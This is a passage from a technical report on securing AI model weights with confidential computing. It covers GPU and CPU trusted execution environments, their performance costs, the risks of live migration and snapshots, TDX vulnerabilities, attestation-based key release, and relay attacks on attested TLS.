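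These protections don't automatically cover traffic between servers. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, using GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode on Blackwell blocks this, so data has to travel from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU. Software in the confidential VM can encrypt the data before it leaves, but the lab has to arrange that itself. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to make the route through the CPUs unnecessary once GPUs and network cards both support it.

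Tech Edition reports that Nvidia's DOCA software for Rubin offers end-to-end network encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second. A lab would need to know where that encryption happens, because if the network card does it, the card handles plaintext and belongs in the TCB.

### Leaving the CPU out of the TCB

Nvidia's design keeps the CPU, its security code and an entire guest operating system in the TCB. Researchers at Huawei and ETH Zurich tried to remove all of these in *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024). They changed the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator so that it can protect a model on a fully malicious host, leaving only the accelerator and its firmware in the TCB.

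The lab first agrees on a key with the accelerator and encrypts both the weights and the small programs that perform each operation. The host copies the ciphertext to the accelerator and queues up a list of tasks. When it gives the command to run the model, the accelerator does the following:

1. It deletes the entries in its own memory-management unit that let the host reach the relevant memory.
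2. It checks the queued tasks and programs against authentication codes.
3. It decrypts the weights and the user's data, and runs the model.
4. It encrypts the output and only then lets the host read that part of its memory.

The first three steps must happen in order, because the host could copy the weights if the accelerator decrypted them before cutting off the host's access. If the accelerator skipped the check, the host could insert a task that copies weights into the output. The firmware also blocks debugging commands. The accelerator must wipe or re-encrypt its memory before the host regains access to it.

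Dhar and colleagues measured a slowdown of 0.91% for GPT-Neo-125M and 0.028% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, both with inputs of about 2,000 tokens. The larger model spends more time computing, so the fixed time for encryption is a smaller share of the total. The researchers did not need new hardware or changes to the standard AI software.

The prototype is still far from what a lab would need. The accelerator had 32 GB of memory, and even a 13-billion-parameter model ran out of space on inputs longer than about 2,000 tokens. A frontier model would need many accelerators and protected links between them. The threat model also excludes side channels. The TCB is much smaller, but the lab still has to trust a minimal Linux kernel that runs on the accelerator's control processor.

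### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured in detail how much TDX and confidential mode slow down workloads. They ran each workload with both features on and then with both off, using one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P CPUs and eight B200 GPUs. They did not test security.

Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic. The delays come from communication, starting with the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer. When the inference program vLLM ran a 9-billion-parameter model on one GPU, it issued about 185 commands for each step of generation. The added time per step is roughly:

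185 × 12.3 µs ≈ 2.28 ms

Without encryption, a step took 4.51 ms and throughput was 1,772 tokens per second. Encryption cut throughput by a third, to 1,179 tokens per second. Recording a whole step as a single command sequence, known as a CUDA graph, avoids most of this slowdown. In a synthetic test, it reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

Another delay affects the inference program SGLang. It normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy. With the standard version, an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost 34% to 39% of its throughput. After Asad and Grunseid patched SGLang to move the copying to a separate thread, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% in their main test. Across ten combinations of input and output length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

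With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink causes a slowdown that software can't remove. It reduces bandwidth by 11% to 18% in direct transfers and makes small transfers about four times slower. Asad and Grunseid put the loss at about 10% for the collective operations in which all GPUs combine their results, but their raw figures for the most common of these, 156 GB/s with encryption and 185 GB/s without, give 16%.

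Nvidia published its own 2026 figures for an HGX B300 server with TDX and similar software patches. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) tested a single H200, an older GPU, and found much larger losses.

| Test | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | 229B MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid, four B200s | Same | 1.5% |
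| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Same model, 1,024 in, 256 out | 14.4% |
| Nvidia, HGX B300 | 397B Qwen3.5, 1,024 in, 1,024 out | 2.0–7.5% |
| Nvidia, HGX B300 | Same model, 8,192 in, 1,024 out | 1.0–3.6% |
| Schambach and colleagues, one H200 | 8B Llama 3.1, 128 in, 128 out | 35–63% |

Differences in test setup explain part of the gap between the results. Schambach and colleagues used a small model and short texts, so each step was quick and fixed delays took up much of its time. The performance loss shrank as they processed more requests at once. The Blackwell tests used large models and patched software, both of which favor confidential mode.

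Nvidia reports performance of "up to 98%" of the normal level in its summary, but its table includes a loss of 7.5%. Asad and Grunseid's headline loss of 1% to 3% also describes a favorable case. Their single runs varied by about two percentage points, and the same eight-GPU setting gave a loss of 4.8% in one series and 1.1% in another. The first row of the table is more reliable because it comes from repeated runs.

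For the hypothetical fleet of 500 servers described earlier, a 3% loss would mean renting about 16 more servers to serve the same number of users, and a 35% loss would mean renting about 270 more. Loading the weights also takes longer, but this hardly matters because each GPU would receive its 125 GB share in about 13 seconds at the encrypted link's 10 GB/s.

### Training in confidential mode

Asad and Grunseid also trained two models on their eight-GPU server. Each training step of a dense 41-billion-parameter model took 13% longer in the 16-bit format bf16 and 24% longer in the 8-bit format FP8. The other model, which has about 43 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, took 11% longer per step. The encrypted traffic between GPUs accounts for the whole slowdown.

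These runs show that training works on one server. A frontier model trains on thousands of GPUs across many servers, and the benchmark did not measure traffic between servers, so the runs leave open whether frontier training would work too.

Suppose several such servers each train a copy of the 41-billion-parameter model and combine their updates after every step. With 16-bit updates split across eight GPUs, each GPU holds about 10 GB. A common method of combining them requires each GPU to send about 20 GB and receive as much. This takes about 0.4 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second network card, but about 2 seconds through the encrypted link at 10 GB/s, or 4 if sending and receiving share that capacity. A step took 15.8 seconds in confidential mode, so the delay might be tolerable in this simple arrangement. Frontier training often splits a single model across servers, which then have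 to exchange data many times within each step, so the encrypted link would probably slow it much more.

### What stays inside the boundary

Even if the hardware works perfectly, the lab must trust all the software in the confidential VM. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* puts any component that can access plaintext weights inside the attested boundary. This software amounts to a lot of code, since the Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines, although any one system uses only part of it.

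| Component | Why the lab must trust it | How the lab can reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Guest kernel | It can read all of the VM's memory | Remove unused drivers and features; patch quickly |
| GPU driver | It negotiates the GPU's keys and can reconfigure the GPU | Review the open-source parts; keep it up to date |
| Inference server and libraries | They handle the weights and users' prompts together | Use few libraries and audit them |
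| Cluster software inside the VM | It may let an administrator run commands there | Remove remote access |
| The lab's own code and settings | A bug or a forgotten debug mode can expose the weights | Test and review each version before approving it |

The GPU's protections depend on this software. Gu and colleagues point out that the confidential VM has full power to configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes over the VM also defeats those protections.

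The host is well placed to attempt such a takeover because the VM depends on it for disks and network connections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the host could pose as a server and send malformed replies to programs in the TEE, such as the one that looks up internet addresses. A bug in how the program reads these replies could let the attacker run code inside the TEE, alongside the weights. An attacker could also get in through users' prompts if the inference server mishandles them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise building the TEE's software from an empty image and adding only the necessary libraries.

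An attacker can sometimes get into a confidential VM without exploiting a bug. Many clusters use Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages packaged programs. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a session inside a confidential VM with full privileges. If the operator runs Kubernetes, the operator's administrators regain the access that the lab had taken from the hypervisor.

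Their solution is to check a particular program separately and release keys to it instead of to the whole VM. They also disable the guest kernel's functions for copying out a program's memory. The extra protection caused no measurable slowdown in their tests. It still relies on the guest kernel to block someone with full privileges on the same machine, so a lab that can run its model without remote sessions is safer removing them.

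## Snapshots, live migration and other ways memory leaves a running machine

Operators copy the memory of running machines for ordinary reasons, such as moving customers off failing hardware or investigating a crash. A copy taken from a virtual machine without a TEE contains everything that was in memory, including any weights.

### What each function copies

A snapshot saves a virtual machine so that someone can restore it later. Many snapshots cover only the disk, but a hypervisor can also save memory and registers. Suspending a machine to disk saves the same data, then stops the machine. A crash dump is a copy of memory that engineers study after a failure. The guest's kernel can write one to its own disk, and the hypervisor can dump a guest's memory at any time. Someone using a debugger attached to the hypervisor can read whatever memory they choose.

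| Function | What it copies | Where the copy goes | Who can start it | Does the guest notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory snapshot | CPU memory, registers, device state | Operator's storage | Operator, or the lab if the cloud offers it | A short pause at most |
| Suspend to disk | Same | Operator's storage | Same | Usually, from the lost time |
| Crash dump by the guest | Guest's CPU memory | Guest's disk | Guest kernel | Yes |
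| Crash dump by the host | Guest's CPU memory | Operator's storage | Operator | A pause at most |
| Debugger | Any chosen memory or registers | Debugger's machine | Operator | Usually not |
| Live migration | CPU memory, registers, device state | Another server | Operator's software | A short pause |
| GPU checkpoint | GPU memory | The program's CPU memory, then often a disk | Someone with access to the operating system that runs the driver | The program stops |

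A hypervisor snapshot generally leaves out the memory of a GPU assigned to the virtual machine, but it still captures the weights if the operating system kept a copy in CPU memory after loading them.

Saving the contents of GPU memory requires the GPU driver. Nvidia's cuda-checkpoint tool stops a program from sending new work to the GPU, waits for current work to finish, then copies the GPU memory into the program's CPU memory and frees the GPU. A second tool can then save the whole program to disk. Schedulers can use this to interrupt a job or restart a model quickly. On a rented virtual machine, the driver runs in the lab's operating system, so the operator can't start a checkpoint without getting into that system. Under managed inference, the operator runs the operating system and can start a checkpoint itself.

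### Live migration step by step

Live migration moves a running virtual machine to another server with almost no interruption. Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* describes the usual sequence:

1. Google's cluster software selects a machine, for example because its server needs an update or shows signs of failing, and notifies the guest.
2. After a waiting period, the software picks a target server, which sets up an empty virtual machine. The two servers authenticate their connection.
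3. The source server sends the guest's memory while the guest keeps running. It tracks the pages that the guest changes in the meantime and sends them again.
4. When further passes bring little benefit, the source pauses the guest and sends the remaining data.
5. The guest resumes on the target. The source forwards network traffic until the network has adjusted, and then Google deletes the old copy.

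The pause can be short because each pass has less to send. If the guest has M gigabytes of memory, changes d gigabytes per second and has a link that carries b gigabytes per second, the amount left after n passes is roughly:

M × (d / b)^n

If a guest has 1,000 GB of memory and changes 1 GB of it per second, the first pass of a live migration over a 12.5 GB/s link takes 80 seconds. During that time 80 GB changes and must be sent again. After three passes about 0.5 GB remains, which takes 0.04 seconds to send while the guest is paused. Weights do not change while a model is answering users, so the first pass copies all of them, and a thief could stop the migration at that point, before the guest pauses.

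Google Cloud does not support live migration for virtual machines with GPUs, for its TPUs (Google's own AI chips) or for bare-metal servers. It stops GPU machines for maintenance instead, with 60 minutes' notice for most types and 10 minutes for its A3 Ultra, A4 and A4X machines. Yandex Cloud also lists live migration as unsupported for GPU machines. Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which divides a GPU among several virtual machines, does support live migration on some platforms. Because practice can differ, a lab on another cloud should ask the provider to say in writing whether it live-migrates GPU machines.

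These exclusions describe what the clouds offer. They do not stop a hypervisor from copying the CPU memory of an ordinary virtual machine.

### How confidential VMs change this

A host that takes a snapshot of a confidential VM cannot read its private memory, and the shared pages should hold nothing secret. Ordinary migration fails because the processor's memory key is temporary and never leaves the chip. Chip makers therefore added exceptions to this isolation for debugging and migration.

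AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX both have a debug flag that, when on, lets the host read the guest's private memory. Developers need it for testing, but a lab should never load real weights into a guest with the flag on. The flag appears in the attestation report, so a key broker can refuse to release the key. Fabricked, the firmware attack mentioned earlier, also uses debug mode. Nvidia's GPUs have a similar developer mode that turns off protections, and the broker should reject that too.

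AMD handles migration through a migration agent, another confidential VM on the same server. The agent decides which servers may receive the guest and handles the keys that protect the guest's exported state. The guest's launch policy determines whether it can have an agent, and the attestation report includes both that policy and an identifier for the agent. A lab that permits an agent has to trust the agent's code as much as the lab's own.

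Intel's equivalent is a migration domain, a small confidential VM that the host attaches to the guest. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, explain how it works:

1. The host attaches a migration domain to the guest before the guest's measurements become final.
2. The migration domains on the two servers check each other's attestation against a policy. The policy sets the oldest acceptable security versions, the permitted guest settings and the protocol version.
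3. The domains exchange keys that the TDX modules generated.
4. The source module encrypts the guest's memory and state. The two hypervisors carry the ciphertext, and the destination module decrypts it.

The guest takes no part in this and is not notified that it is moving. Intel supplies a reference version of the migration domain, but TDX does not authenticate the program or set rules for its policy, which the platform's owner provides. A carelessly written policy could allow a move to a server with known flaws. The attestation report includes a measurement of the domain and its policy, and the lab has to decide whether to accept them. Swidowski and colleagues note that Intel has proposed building the migration domain into the TDX module, which would take it out of the cloud provider's control.

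### The Microsoft and Google reviews of TDX 1.5

Two cloud companies have worked with Intel to review TDX 1.5, the version that introduced live migration. Hania, Villard and colleagues (2024) describe a four-month study in *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*. Microsoft's researchers wrote an emulator that runs the TDX module without TDX hardware. The team examined 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities, four of them in migration.

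One migration flaw allowed a host to forge attestation. The host could create its own guest and its own migration domain, which gave it the key to the exported data. It could then replace the guest's measurements with those of a program a customer trusted. The import function did not check whether the guest allowed migration, so the host could even mark the forged guest as non-migratable. A lab whose key broker accepted only non-migratable guests could still have sent its key to the attacker.

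Intel fixed this by making the report always show the migration domain attached at the destination, and by checking the migration flag on import. It also removed a feature that could let a host attach a malicious migration domain to a guest that had already passed attestation.

The later review with Google took five months in 2025, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. Swidowski and colleagues report that TDX 1.5 added 34,862 lines to the module's code. They read its functions, used automated code analysis, and built a toolkit to test attacks on a real server. They also had Google's Gemini language model examine 97 functions for code that could leak data through speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed. Gemini produced about 200 reports in five hours, and the team spent about three days narrowing these to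 16 plausible cases. Intel had already fixed nine, five were new, and the other two could not be exploited on current hardware.

The review found five vulnerabilities, the most serious of which was CVE-2025-30513. The TDX module can interrupt an import partway through so that the hypervisor can do other work. During the interruption, the module accepted a command for setting up a new guest. That command could leave the debug flag on even if it failed, and the module did not check the flag again when the import resumed. The host could then obtain the key to the migration data and read the protected guest's memory.

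Swidowski and colleagues demonstrated this on a single server acting as both source and destination. A host could therefore start a migration, never finish it, and keep reading the original guest's memory while that guest ran. The guest had to be migratable, but the attack worked even if the migration domain was trustworthy and the guest had passed attestation with debugging off. SecurityWeek, citing Google, reports that a migration can occur at any point in a guest's life, so the host could wait until the lab had loaded its weights.

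The other four vulnerabilities leaked the TDX module's own memory. One, in the code that reads migration data, exposed up to 8 kB at a time. An attacker could exploit it through their own guest, so a lab could not avoid it by forbidding migration for its guest. Swidowski and colleagues therefore recommend a setting that disables migration for a whole server and appears in attestation. Until such a setting exists, the migration code stays in the TCB of every guest on TDX 1.5, including guests that don't use migration.

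They also tested whether a host could learn when a page changed by exporting it repeatedly and comparing the ciphertexts. The attack failed because the module uses a new counter value for each export. They estimate that making the counter repeat would take about 2,285 years.

Intel (2026) scored CVE-2025-30513 at 8.4 out of 10. It fixed the flaw by adding a separate state that blocks the setup command once a guest's import has begun. Intel supplied corrected modules between September and December 2025, and Intel and Google published the findings on February 10, 2026. The fixes are in module versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 onwards, depending on the processor. Google had never enabled live migration for TDX in production, so the flaw did not expose its customers' guests, but other operators may have enabled it. The review did not cover the migration domain's own code, which was not ready,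 or a closed-source Intel component that checks the server's configuration.

### Signs of a copy

A tenant can see some signs of a migration or stop, but most of them depend on the operator:

| Sign | What it may reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | A planned migration or stop | The operator sends it |
| Log entry | A completed migration | The operator keeps the log |
| Clock jump | A pause | Memory can leave before any pause |
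| New attestation report | Changed settings, software versions or processor | It describes the machine only at that moment |
| GPU program stops | A checkpoint | An intruder who controls the guest kernel could hide it |

Google Cloud notes that the guest's clock can appear to jump by up to five seconds during a migration. A guest can detect this by comparing its clock with an outside source, although a busy server can also cause short delays. The tenant gets no reliable sign when a hypervisor reads an ordinary guest's memory, copies a disk or starts a migration without finishing it.

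Repeated attestation helps only a little. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system from Manifold Labs that rents GPU servers from anonymous owners. Its confidential VMs attest again about every 72 minutes, and its key service ties each VM to a single IP address. This makes it harder to start a copied disk elsewhere, but a live migration normally keeps the same IP address. The 80-second copy in the earlier example would also fit easily between two checks.

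TDX reports can also be out of date. Swidowski and colleagues point out that a report may not reflect a firmware update until the operator restarts the program that signs reports. The guest receives no signal to request a new report, even after a migration.

### What the lab can forbid, and the cost

The lab can rule out most of these copies before it releases the key to the weights. Its key broker should refuse any guest that:

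- has debugging enabled on the CPU or GPU;
- allows migration or has a migration agent or domain attached;
- runs a TDX module or AMD firmware older than a version the lab has approved.

The broker can check these settings only if the attestation is genuine, so the forgery flaw makes the version requirement as important as the flags.

Inside the guest, the lab should disable hibernation, GPU checkpointing and the GPU error dumps that Nvidia's software can write. It can also turn off the kernel's crash dumps in production. If its engineers need them, the guest can encrypt each dump with a public key whose matching private key stays on the lab's premises.

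Without migration, the guest has to stop whenever its server needs maintenance. If each of the 500 servers in the earlier example stops for 30 minutes once a month, the fleet loses 250 of its 360,000 server-hours, or about 0.07%, and other servers can handle users' requests in the meantime. Maintenance disrupts training more, because a job that spans all 500 servers would stop about every 86 minutes if the operator serviced them one at a time. The lab would need the operator to service many of them at once.

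The lab would face these stops on Google's GPU machines even if it allowed migration. Forbidding migration adds downtime mainly on CPU-only machines, such as the one that runs the key broker, and even there Google Cloud offers live migration for confidential VMs only on two machine types, which use AMD's older SEV. A lab can run two brokers on separate servers so that one keeps working while the other is down.

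## Attestation and the chip makers' keys

The key broker uses signed reports to decide whether a machine may have the key to the weights. In an ordinary Kubernetes cluster, a program identifies itself with an account to get its secrets. As Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains, the service that holds the secrets then has to trust the Kubernetes control plane, which the operator may run. With attestation, the broker trusts the companies that made the chips instead.

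### One release of the weight key

Suppose one of the 500 servers in the earlier example restarts. It has a confidential VM, eight GPUs and an encrypted copy of the weights on disk, and the lab runs the key broker on its own premises. A careful release goes like this:

1. The VM contacts the broker, which replies with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The VM creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
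3. The VM asks each GPU for a signed report that includes the nonce.
4. The VM asks the CPU for a report. This report has a free field, which the VM fills with a hash of the nonce, its new public key and the eight GPU reports.
5. The broker checks the signature on each report, then the chain of certificates that links the signing key to the chip maker's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate.
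6. The broker asks the makers whether they have revoked any of these certificates.
7. The broker compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes it expects. Makers publish these for their firmware, and the lab calculates them for its own VM image.
8. The broker encrypts ("wraps") the weight key with the VM's public key and sends it. Only the holder of the private key can unwrap it.

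Attestation takes little time. In *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, Sardar (2026) quotes measurements by Markus Rudy, who tested the confidential computing product Contrast. Connecting and producing a CPU report took about 1 second on TDX and 0.14 seconds on SEV-SNP, and checking the TDX report took another 0.34 seconds. The GPU reports add more time, but loading the weights takes about 13 seconds anyway.

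### The release rule

For a nonce n, a public key p and the set of chips that sent reports, the broker's rule is:

Release ⇔ Fresh(n) ∧ Bound(p) ∧ Joined ∧ for every chip x: [Signed(x) ∧ Unrevoked(x) ∧ Approved(x) ∧ Configured(x) ∧ Listed(x)]

Every term has to be true. Leaving one out creates a specific gap:

| Term | Meaning | What gets through without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | The reports include this release's nonce | An old report, from before an attacker took over the machine |
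| Bound | The CPU report covers the VM's public key | A genuine report forwarded by an attacker, who substitutes their own public key and receives the weight key |
| Joined | The VM uses the same GPUs that sent the reports | Reports from protected GPUs, while the VM loads the weights into an unprotected one |
| Signed | The certificate chain leads to the maker's root | A report that anyone wrote and signed with their own key |
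| Unrevoked | The maker has not withdrawn a certificate | A chip whose key the maker knows is stolen |
| Approved | The measurements match the reference values | A genuine chip running the attacker's program |
| Configured | Debugging and migration are off, and versions are recent | The right program on a machine whose host can read its memory |
| Listed | The chip is one the lab expects to use | A genuine machine in the attacker's own workshop |

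The broker cannot check Joined directly. It relies on the VM's software to set up an encrypted session with the GPUs that sent reports, and the CPU report identifies that software.

If a broker accepts a certificate when the maker's revocation service doesn't respond, an attacker who controls the network can bypass the check simply by blocking the request. Rejecting the certificate is safer, but an outage at the maker could then stop the lab's servers from restarting. The lab can reduce this problem by storing recent signed responses for a limited time.

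### From the secret in the chip to the signed report

Gu and colleagues traced how an Nvidia H100 produces its attestation report. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key, the Device Identity Key, into fuses on the chip, where only the GPU's security processor can use it. When the GPU starts, it runs permanent boot code first and authenticates its firmware. It then combines the Device Identity Key with measurements of the firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware would produce a different attestation key.

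The attestation key signs the report. Five certificates connect it to Nvidia:

| Certificate | Signed by | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Itself | Its own stored copy, in place of the one from the driver |
| Model | Root | Nvidia driver |
| Provisioner | Model | Nvidia driver |
| Device Identity | Provisioner | GPU |
| Attestation | The GPU's fused key | GPU |

The verifier uses its own copy of the root because an attacker who had altered the driver could supply a false root and build a false chain on it.

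The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier uses those versions to download Nvidia's signed lists of reference values, which have their own certificate chain. If any measurement differs from the allowed values, the GPU fails attestation.

In the setup that Gu and colleagues studied, the verifier ran inside the confidential VM. A broker using such a verifier never examines the GPU's report directly. It relies on the CPU report as evidence that an approved program did the checking, so a forged CPU report defeats the GPU check too. Sending the GPU reports to the broker gives the lab a second check, but the lab still depends on the VM to use those GPUs.

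Some boards add a security controller made by another company, Microchip, which authenticates the GPU's lowest-level firmware. The GPU's own boot code repeats this check, so a malicious controller alone should not be able to get unsigned firmware past the boot code.

### Verification by the maker or by the lab

A lab can check reports with its own software or send them to Nvidia's remote attestation service or Intel Trust Authority, which check them and return a signed verdict. The security blog Unmitigated Risk recommends an independent verifier because a customer whose cloud provider both runs the TEE and checks its reports is still trusting the provider. Intel's service is independent of the cloud provider, but not of the chip's maker when it checks an Intel processor.

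| Item | Maker's service | Lab's own verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Root certificates | Maker | Maker, with a copy stored by the lab |
| Firmware reference values | Maker | Maker, though the lab can approve each version itself |
| Reference value for the VM image | Lab | Lab |
| Revocation lists | Maker | Maker, plus the lab's own list of banned chips |
| Final verdict | Maker's service signs it | Lab's software calculates it |

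If the lab checks the reports itself, it no longer has to trust the verdict service or its signing key, and the maker cannot approve new firmware without the lab's knowledge. The lab still cannot produce a root key for someone else's chip, and it cannot know what correct firmware should contain unless the maker publishes the source code.

The lab needs its own list of banned chips and versions because makers can be slow to revoke trust in flawed ones. SGX.Fail, a 2022 study of Intel's older TEE, SGX, found that machines with known flaws still passed as trusted months after the flaws were disclosed, according to Unmitigated Risk.

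### What the holder of a maker's keys could forge

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, by Gloria Z (2026), identifies the difficulty of auditing hardware as probably the biggest problem with TEEs. Makers hold several kinds of key, and a thief could do different things with each:

| Stolen key | What the thief could forge | The lab's defense |
|---|---|---|
| Root key, or one that certifies devices | Any report from an invented chip | A list of the real chips' certificates |
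| Firmware-signing key | Malicious firmware that genuine chips accept | The lab's own list of approved firmware hashes |
| Key for reference values | Approval of malicious firmware | The same list |
| Key for revocation answers | An assurance that a stolen key is still good | The lab's own list of banned chips |
| One chip's attestation key | Any report from that chip | Revocation, once someone notices the theft |

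In the 500-server example, the lab would list the certificates of 4,000 GPUs and 1,000 CPUs and update the list whenever the operator replaced a part. A thief with Nvidia's root key could still forge a certificate for a nonexistent GPU, but the broker would reject it because it would not be on the list.

These defenses work much less well against the maker itself. A lab cannot check whether the maker kept copies of the secrets it fused into the chips, and a maker with those copies could sign reports as any chip on the lab's list. The maker could also build a chip that reports the correct measurements while running something else, which would not require forging a signature. A government that can compel the maker has the same options. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so choosing among them does not help a lab that fears the US government. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s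 remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, is among those questioning whether confidential computing can provide real digital sovereignty.

Requiring reports from both a CPU maker and a GPU maker does not mean that a thief must compromise both. With a forged CPU report, a thief can add genuine reports from real GPUs and receive the weight key directly. With a forged GPU report, a thief can trick a genuine VM into sending the weights to a false GPU. If the makers' chances of compromise are a and b and are independent, the chance that the lab is exposed is:

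1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

For small values this is about a + b. Each additional chip that handles plaintext adds another maker whose keys must stay safe.

Attackers have extracted secrets from fuses. Unmitigated Risk reports that the researcher Mark Ermolov obtained SGX's "Global Wrapping Key" from an Intel Gemini Lake processor in March 2026. No software update can change a secret stored in fuses. Gemini Lake is a low-cost PC processor, so this result does not show that Intel's current server chips have the same weakness. Attackers with physical access have also extracted attestation keys from server processors.

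### AMD's microcode-signing flaw

An attacker may not need a maker's key if the chip checks signatures badly. AMD issues updates to its CPUs' microcode, the low-level code that controls how a CPU carries out instructions, and the CPU should accept only updates that AMD has signed. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed in February 2025 that AMD's signature check used an insecure hash (CVE-2024-56161), so an attacker could load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP.

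A digital signature normally covers a hash of the data, since the data may be long. This is safe only if nobody can find different data with the same hash. If the hash is weak, an attacker can construct such data, and AMD's old signature will be valid for it, so the attacker doesn't need to steal AMD's signing key.

Before Google found this flaw, the release rule would not have caught an attack that used it. The nonce could be fresh, the chip genuine, its certificate valid and the VM image the one the lab approved, so the wrapped key would go to the right VM. But malicious microcode could change how the CPU ran that VM, at a level below everything the lab had measured. The operator is well placed to attempt this because the host's software loads microcode updates.

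Once AMD had a fix, a lab could exclude unpatched machines by raising the minimum version in the Configured term. The lab remains exposed to similar flaws that nobody has reported. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes another attack, which forged AMD reports through a server's boot firmware.

### Attested connections to the wrong machine

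A genuine report can also come from a different machine than the one at the other end of the connection. Most internet connections use TLS, a protocol that encrypts traffic and authenticates the server, and attested TLS adds a TEE's report. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) warns that a valid TLS identity and a valid report are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

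In a relay attack, the attacker connects to a genuine TEE, obtains its report and presents it to the client as the attacker's own. The client then sends its secrets to the attacker. In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects a connection from the intended server to another machine. That machine may be a genuine TEE running the approved program, but in a place where the attacker can open it up.

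Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied designs that attest during the handshake, the opening exchange of a TLS connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of tying the report to the connection. These used the client's nonces, the server's public key, a value derived from the start of the handshake, and combinations of these. All seven allowed relay attacks.

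The weakest designs include only a nonce in the report, which an attacker can forward to a genuine TEE. A design that also includes the server's public key is stronger, because the attacker has to obtain the matching private key. The underlying problem in all seven designs is that the report refers to a server that TLS has not yet authenticated. Sardar and colleagues ranked how closely a report can be tied to a connection. The strongest level ties it to the keys that encrypt application data, which would include a weight key in transit. None of the seven designs reached even the weakest level.

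| System | What ties the report to the connection |
|---|---|
| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | Client's TLS nonce |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Attestation nonce and server's public key |
| Cocos AI | Attestation nonce and server's public key |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's proof of concept | Attestation nonce and server's public key |

The official vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, lists only Cocos AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both SEV-SNP and TDX. According to the record, an attacker must first extract the temporary TLS private key through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in speculative execution. The record listed no patch when NVD published it in March 2026. The claim that the other three systems are vulnerable rests on the researchers' own analysis. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*,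 Sardar (2026) adds that the security company Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system without using formal methods and did not find the attack.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw affects one way of combining attestation with a connection and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. He recommends attesting first and providing secrets afterwards. He works for Anjuna, which sells a system designed this way, but his distinction is sound. In the release described earlier, an attacker who relays the messages receives only a wrapped key. An attacker who also extracts the VM's private key can unwrap it, so the VM should create a new key pair for each release and delete it afterwards.

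The standards work is unfinished. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, has a working group called SEAT for attested connections. Three proposals for attesting during or alongside the handshake were vulnerable. Sardar argues that securing such designs would require changing TLS messages or how TLS derives its keys, and SEAT's charter forbids both.

The alternative is to attest after the handshake but before sending any secrets. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this with an existing TLS extension. Both ends can calculate a value from the secrets of their shared connection, and the TEE includes that value in its report. A relay attacker has two connections with different values, so the value in the report doesn't match the client's and the client rejects it.

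That proposal is still a draft, and Sardar helped write it, so he is not a neutral judge between the two approaches. According to his comparison, Google, Microsoft and the confidential computing company SCONE already attest after the handshake. In slides from July 2026, Sardar (2026) listed five more vulnerabilities under private disclosure, three of them rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity.

### Proving where the machine is

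A secure connection can still lead to a genuine TEE in the wrong building. The lab's main protection against this is its list of chip certificates, but a dishonest operator that supplies those certificates can include one from a machine it has prepared for a physical attack.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding proof of which organization holds a machine, so that a client can reject genuine TEEs that belong to strangers. This protects a lab against outsiders who buy their own servers, but not against the organization that endorses the machines.

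Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried to identify and locate rented GPUs without a maker's key. They measured how long each part of a GPU takes to reach memory, which gives a physical fingerprint. To find the GPU's location, they timed how quickly its server answers computers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the response time sets a maximum distance. With 169 network probes, they placed a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center and rejected all 11 false locations they tested.

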